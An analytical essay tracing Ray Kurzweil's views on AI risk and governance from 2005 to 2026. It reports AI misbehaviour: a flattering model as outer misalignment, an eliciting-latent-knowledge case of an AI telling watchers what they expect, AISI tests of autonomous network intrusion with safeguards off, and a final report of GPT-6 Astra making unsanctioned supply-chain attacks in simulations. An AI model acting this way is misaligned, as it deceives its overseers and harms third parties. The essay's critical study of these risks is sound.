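Kurzweil notes in the essay that most AI practitioners thought human-level AI was several decades away, while he expected it in 2029. "Either way," he writes, "we do have time to devise ethical standards." This is less comforting on his date than on theirs, because his left fifteen years and he doesn't estimate how long the work would take. The Fiscal Times' *2029*, a contemporary report, pointed out that nobody knew whether his date would hold. Opinions varied widely. When Ford asked in 2018 for the year by which there would be a 50 percent chance of human-level AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200.

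By the time of his Council on Foreign Relations interview, Kurzweil had helped draw up a set of AI principles at a new Asilomar conference. He called many of them "somewhat vague" but expected them to become more specific, as he said the biotechnology guidelines had.

The essay's one proposal for built-in protection is that developers should clearly define each AI program's mission and add encrypted safeguards against unauthorized use. Encryption would help against a thief, but not against an authorized owner who meant harm or a program that did something its owner never wanted. Defining the mission is meant to address that last case, but a clear definition can still be wrong, as Yudkowsky had pointed out to Hibbard.

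The Time essay differs most from the 2005 book in omitting Kurzweil's view that no purely technical strategy could work against strong AI. His position on what to do next was close to that of Hawking and Musk, whom he was answering. In January 2015 they signed an open letter that praised AI's potential to end disease and poverty and called for research on how to avoid its pitfalls.

### Better institutions

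Kurzweil writes that the most important protection is to work on "our human governance and social institutions" and to keep advancing the social ideals that have already reduced violence. He had reached much the same conclusion in 2005, but here he leaves out the argument that led him to it.

He gave a better argument in January 2017, on a panel at the new Asilomar conference. Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* quotes him asking the audience to imagine that engineers had built the safest possible AI but the political system had become "totalitarian and evil". The safe AI would then serve an evil government. This is a good reason to care about politics as well as engineering. But good engineering would still matter under a decent government, which could adopt an AI whose makers had misjudged it.

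He was vague about what the institutions should do. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Nicholas Thompson, the editor of *Wired*, offered him several policies to choose from, including a government-run national AI project. Kurzweil chose open source, mentioned privacy, and said it wasn't clear what the right answers were. Two months earlier, he had told Lev-Ram (2017), in *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn't Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*, that decisions in Washington and other capitals have no impact on the basic trends in technology. If that's true, governments can still influence how people use AI, but they have to keep pace with the technology.

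His own figures suggest that institutions would struggle to keep up. If the rate of deaths in war fell three-hundredfold over six centuries, it halved about every 73 years. He told Thompson that the price of computing halves every year. The comparison is crude, but he gives no reason to expect institutions to improve fast enough.

### "Difficult episodes"

Kurzweil was much blunter about the dangers when people asked him directly. Musk had told Dowd he was bewildered that Kurzweil wasn't worried. Kurzweil replied, "That's not true. I'm the one who articulated the dangers." He told her that our AI "may be friendly and may not", and that if it wasn't, we might have to fight it with an even smarter AI on our side.

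When Thompson asked what worried him, Kurzweil said he was optimistic that humanity would make it through, but "not as optimistic that there won't be difficult episodes", and gave the Second World War as his example. This suggests that his optimism was about humanity's survival, and that he could remain optimistic while expecting tens of millions of deaths along the way.

He was also doubtful about a ban on autonomous weapons. Countries can do without smallpox, he said, but the drone that delivers medicine to a hospital could deliver a weapon instead. This is an awkward case for fine-grained relinquishment, because the same design is both useful and dangerous. Others in the field were willing to promise not to build such weapons, and Ford records that more than 160 AI companies and 2,400 researchers did so in July 2018.

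In the last question, Jaime Yassif of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, asked what technologists should do to reduce existential risk. Kurzweil answered that no "little subroutine" would keep an AI benign. He said that if something more powerful than us wants to destroy us, the best strategy is to have avoided that situation, and the next best is to find a more intelligent AI to take our side. Otherwise he repeated his 2005 advice about practising good values, and again admitted that it was "not foolproof". He still held this position, though he had left it out of the essay three years earlier.

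The smarter AI ally doesn't solve his problem. If intelligence is inherently uncontrollable, people can't control the ally either, and the more intelligent it is, the more they have to trust it. They would need to know how to make a friendly AI before they could use one for protection.

### The letter he didn't sign, and the statement he did

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained why he hadn't signed. He thought the criterion was "too vague to be practical". He also saw a serious coordination problem, because those who paused might fall far behind companies or nations that didn't. He thought the signers' concerns could be addressed in "a more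 tailored way" without delaying work on medicine, education and renewable energy.

The first objection is fair, since "more powerful than GPT-4" doesn't specify what a laboratory should measure. It also fits his position in 2005, when he accepted moratoriums only if they were well defined. But a better definition would resolve this objection, because it concerns only the wording.

Events supported Kurzweil on coordination, since more than 30,000 people signed the letter and no pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organized it, told The Guardian (2023) that company executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom", though he had never expected the letter to stop them. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, one of those companies, would not commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023). But a coordination problem can equally be a reason to seek a binding agreement. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind,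 had described the same race on the January 2017 panel, according to the Trustless Computing Association. He saw it as a problem to solve because developers in a race cut corners on safety, whereas Kurzweil treated it as a reason not to stop. Kurzweil also didn't say what his more tailored way would be.

Yudkowsky refused to sign for the opposite reason. He wrote in Time that the letter asked for too little, although a six-month pause would be better than none.

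Kurzweil signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released in May 2023. It calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He is listed as "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary, Google", and Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Signing didn't require him to change his position, since he had called AI a potentially existential risk for years and the statement doesn't call for slowing AI development.

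## What does The Singularity Is Nearer say about alignment, defence and regulation?

Kurzweil returned to the dangers in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), which has a twenty-page chapter called "Peril" and an eighty-four-page chapter on how life is getting better. On 25 June 2024 Time published his argument about AI in *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024), an essay adapted from the book. Some of the argument is almost unchanged from 2005 and 2014, but he now also recommends technical research on alignment and approves of government action.

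### Four dangers

A reviewer for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, reports that the chapter covers nuclear weapons, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI. Kurzweil thinks AI could make nuclear command systems smarter, so that a faulty sensor is less likely to start a war. The reviewer objects that Kurzweil never considers whether AI itself might start a war.

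In the Time essay, Kurzweil treats humanity's handling of nuclear weapons as a success. Most people around him in his youth thought nuclear war almost inevitable, and he credits human wisdom for preventing it. Luck probably helped too. In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system signalled an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the alarm was false.

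Kurzweil wants laboratories to defend against engineered pathogens by sequencing a new virus in about a day and using AI to design a vaccine or drug soon afterwards. In 2005 he had preferred medicines that work against many viruses at once. The COVID-19 pandemic was a test of the newer plan. "We found the COVID vaccine in two days," he said in Barcelona in March 2025, according to *Ray Kurzweil*, LifeArchitect's collection of interview transcripts. Moderna did design its vaccine about that fast, in January 2020. American regulators authorized it eleven months later, after trials, and by then the disease had killed more than 1.5 million people. AI can shorten the design stage further, but in this case that would have saved only a couple of days.

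Kurzweil still proposes the "immune system" he described in 2005 as the defence against nanobots, and the objection his imaginary Darwin raises to it applies as much now as it did then.

Kurzweil has more to say about how AI could do harm than he did in 2005. The Cato reviewer lists three risks from the chapter. The first is misuse, in which an AI obeys operators who want to hurt someone. The second is outer misalignment, in which well-meaning programmers give the AI instructions that don't match their aims. The third is inner misalignment, in which the AI learns a harmful way of reaching its goal. If a company rewards an AI for satisfied customers and gets one that flatters them, the misalignment is outer, because the company chose a bad target. It would be inner if the target were sound but the AI had learned some other habit that happened to score well in training. Yudkowsky's objection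 to Hibbard's happiness-seeking machines was about outer misalignment.

### Who is the human in "human control"?

Kurzweil opens the Time essay with a 2023 US declaration that urged states to keep nuclear weapons under human control. He thinks the idea of human control is less clear than it sounds. If people authorize an AI to stop an incoming nuclear attack, they have to decide how much it may do on its own, and an AI that could stop the attack could also launch one. He calls AI "inherently dual-use" and repeats his hospital drone example.

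He then asks what "human" will mean once people connect their brains to computers. He expects this to start in the 2030s and human thinking to be largely nonbiological by the end of that decade. So he advises against relying on "the unstable distinction between humans and AI" and says we should work on making AI systems safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing.

Kurzweil concedes more here than he seems to notice. In 2005, the merger of humans and AI was his main reason to expect that AI would share human values. In The Singularity Is Nearer, the merger weakens a safeguard, because the officer who approves a missile launch would be thinking partly with AI. If that AI has the wrong goals, the officer's approval offers little protection. Engineers would therefore need to solve alignment before people merge with AI, rather than rely on the merger to solve it.

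### Autonomous weapons and the arms race

Kurzweil doubts that a ban on autonomous weapons can work. He argues that if an enemy sent advanced AI-controlled machines, you would want your own side to have more intelligent ones. He gives this as the main reason the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has made little progress. By 2024, every major military power except China had declined to endorse the campaign. China endorsed it in 2018 but later explained that it wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, not their development.

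Kurzweil also warns against an arms race. Superintelligent AI could decide a war and would bring huge economic benefits, so military powers have strong reasons to race for it and may neglect alignment as they do. In 2023 he had mentioned competition only as a reason not to pause AI development, so it is progress that he now recognizes it could make AI less safe.

Kurzweil's argument about weapons is the reasoning that starts an arms race, in which each side builds more intelligent machines because the other might. The usual way out is a treaty that each side can verify, but he doesn't discuss verification. His pessimism may be justified for weapons, since a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without any change an inspector could see by looking at it.

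He is also pessimistic about restricting AI in general, writing that it is "very difficult to usefully restrict" any fundamental AI capability because the basic idea behind general intelligence is so broad. That is a good reason to think nobody can ban the idea, but a weaker reason to think nobody can limit the largest systems. Training them takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, and governments can count chips and find data centres much more easily than they can police ideas.

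### Getting an AI to report what it knows

Kurzweil supports efforts to make AI explain its decisions, but he expects that people won't fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions even when it explains them. In the same way, if a Go program far better than any human explained its moves, even the best player in the world wouldn't fully understand them.

Kurzweil sees promise in "eliciting latent knowledge", research that aims to get an AI to report all the relevant information it has instead of what it predicts people want to hear. Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, set out the problem in 2021 with a hypothetical example. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and the diamond's owners watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and fixes a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may have enough information to detect the theft,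 but the owners need a way to get it to report this.

Training the AI to answer is the hard part, because the owners can reward only the answers they believe are correct. One AI might learn to report what it knows, and another might learn to report what a person watching the camera would conclude. Both earn the same reward whenever the owners can tell what happened. Their answers differ only when the camera footage misleads the owners, which is when the owners need the truth.

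A solution would avoid Kurzweil's worry about Go, because people can benefit from an AI's honest answer to a short question without following its reasoning. It is harder to reconcile with his 2005 claim that no purely technical strategy could work against strong AI. He doesn't say in the essay whether he still believes this. Perhaps he would answer that this research is meant to make an AI honest rather than only contain it, as a barrier does. Hibbard made roughly that objection to him in 2005, so this answer would mean that Hibbard was right.

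### The Asilomar principles and the governments

Kurzweil attended the 2017 Asilomar conference, which produced twenty-three principles for AI that the Future of Life Institute published. He singles out two on transparency. If an AI causes harm, people should be able to find out why, and if an AI takes part in a court's decision, a competent human authority should be able to audit its explanation. He says the commitments leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, and President Biden's executive order a few months later, closely reflect both principles.

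This gives the principles too much credit. The companies mostly promised to test models before release, protect them from theft and label AI-made content, which is not the same as being able to explain why a system did harm. Another principle, that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI, depends on the distinction between humans and AI that Kurzweil calls unstable.

He also finds "encouraging signs" in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries pledged to prioritize safe AI development, in the EU AI Act, and in a 2024 United Nations resolution. In 2017 he said that decisions in Washington had no impact on basic trends in technology. Now he writes that early regulation will inevitably contain mistakes, and that the key question is how quickly policymakers can learn and adapt.

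President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, and at a follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint statement. The EU AI Act is still in force and applies in stages. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 but did not gain the power to fine makers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

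That timetable supports Joshua Huminski's criticism of the book in his July 2024 review for the Diplomatic Courier. Huminski thought Kurzweil left AI's downsides to the very end and then dismissed them. His better argument uses Kurzweil's own law of accelerating returns. If change keeps getting faster, society and politics will have less time to adjust than they had for any earlier technology, so their past recoveries are weak evidence that they will recover again. Kurzweil agrees that the speed of adaptation is the key question, but he doesn't estimate it.

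### What he kept and what he changed

Several passages in the essay have close ancestors in his earlier work.

| Subject | Earlier version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | AI will be in our bodies and brains, so it will be us (2005) | AI comes from a "deeply integrated economic infrastructure", so "in an important sense" it will be us |
| The market | Each step towards strong AI must win acceptance (2005) | The same, as "one hopeful argument" |
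| Institutions | Working on them is the most important protection (2014) | The most important approach is to "protect and improve on" them |
| Access to AI | One or two billion people already have it (2014) | We should "work toward" distributing its powers broadly |

The change in the first row matters most. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil expected AI to share human values because it would be physically part of people. In the essay, he infers shared values from AI's origins in the economy, but the same economy also produced cigarettes, which harm the people who buy them. The last row shows a sensible change, from describing wide access to AI as a reassuring fact to describing it as a goal.

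### Would AI be "us" in time?

Kurzweil's dates weaken the merger argument. He expects human-level AI by 2029, brain interfaces in the 2030s, and largely nonbiological thinking in the late 2030s. Even if everyone got an interface in 2030, people would still do most of their thinking with biological brains for several years after AI had reached human level. During those years AI would be separate from people, and its values would depend on how well its makers had aligned it.

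AI would also be improving. The publisher's jacket copy for *The Singularity Is Nearer* says it will become superintelligent during the 2030s. In 2005 Kurzweil had a reason to expect a slower pace, because he thought an "era of consolidation" (quoted by MIRI) would follow 2029. In the new book, as quoted in The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, he expects "stunning rates of progress" once AI development no longer has to wait for people, who work much more slowly than computers.

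In October 2024, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked Kurzweil why the Singularity would take until 2045 if AI reaches human level in 2029 and keeps doubling. Kurzweil replied that AI would exceed human abilities in the 2030s, but that the Singularity means people expanding their own intelligence a millionfold by merging with it, according to the transcript in *Ray Kurzweil*. The later date therefore allows time for people to catch up. He rejected a sudden intelligence explosion and expected exponential growth, though he admitted that the two would come to look similar.

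Brain-computer interfaces are still limited. Kurzweil told Diamandis that two paralysed people could control a computer through brain implants made by Neuralink, Musk's company, but that this was not like having access to your own mind. He is counting on nanorobots for that. A critic in the Human Life Review says there is no evidence that people and computers can become one thing. If this means any connection at all, the claim is too strong, because the implants work. But using them to move a cursor does not extend a person's thinking.

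Human-level AI could also arrive early. According to TeamDay's *Why Ray Kurzweil's 30-Year Predictions Keep Landing*, Kurzweil allows that people might accept in 2027 or 2028 that AI has reached human level. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts think superintelligent AI could come as soon as 2027. Unless the interfaces also come sooner, each year earlier that AI arrives adds a year in which it is not "us". In the book's introduction, Kurzweil says that people will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt, but his own dates suggest otherwise.

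### Is defence keeping pace?

Kurzweil is "cautiously optimistic" partly because he expects AI to improve people's ability to deal with the threats it creates. He first made this argument about computer viruses. Some of the best recent evidence also concerns computer security and comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the UK set up around the time of the Bletchley summit.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had beaten AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

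The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. As Thesis9 points out, the result doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

The test also measured only attack. Defenders can use the same skill to find their own weaknesses first, as Kurzweil would expect. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) reports that the British government was already trying frontier models in its own cyber defence by June. The defensive tools may therefore exist, but getting people to use them takes time. An attacker can use a weakness as soon as a model finds it, whereas a hospital may take months to repair one in a machine it can't switch off. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports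 that, after the December result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organizations must reassess their resilience now.

The strongest models are closed, meaning that only their makers hold the files needed to run them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, reach the same abilities later, and AISI regards this lag as time for defenders to prepare. AISI found that the lag was six to ten months in 2025 and shorter in 2026. It had shrunk to about four months, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, though AISI did not know whether open models would match the latest jumps as quickly. Kurzweil recommended open source in 2017 and still wants the powers of AI broadly distributed. The faster that happens, the less time defenders have, and he doesn't discuss this trade-off in the essay.

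### Power, and his remarks since the book

The New Republic's reviewer complained of the book's "general lack of suspicion" about what states and companies intend. The Cato reviewer, from a very different political position, had nearly the same worry. He mostly shared Kurzweil's permissive view of innovation but feared that it might be naive and that Kurzweil overlooked governments that would use AI to watch and censor their own people.

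Kurzweil knows about this danger. When an interviewer in Barcelona asked why he was so sure that superintelligence wouldn't turn hostile, he said he was "not totally optimistic" and mentioned superpowers that want to control people. But his remedies, better institutions and widely distributed AI, both need the cooperation of the people who already hold power.

The interviewer then asked whether people would keep control of AI systems. Kurzweil replied that information was getting more positive and that people get more powerful methods for solving problems as they create more of them. Earlier in the talk he had said that AI "hallucinations", or confident false statements, were becoming rarer, but a more accurate system isn't necessarily easier to control. He had also avoided a direct answer in October 2024, when Diamandis told him that Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put the chance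 of a bad outcome at 20 percent. Kurzweil compared AI to fire, which cooks our food and burns us, and gave no figure of his own.

Kurzweil repeated the merger argument in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), published that November. He said AI "did not come from Mars", because people created it and it expands who they are. He now advises Subsense, a brain-interface company, so he also has a professional interest in the merger. In the same article, the philosopher Susan Schneider warned that after too many changes, the person who remains may not be you. Joy had raised the same doubt in 2000.

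GPT-6 Astra was also built by people. In September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.
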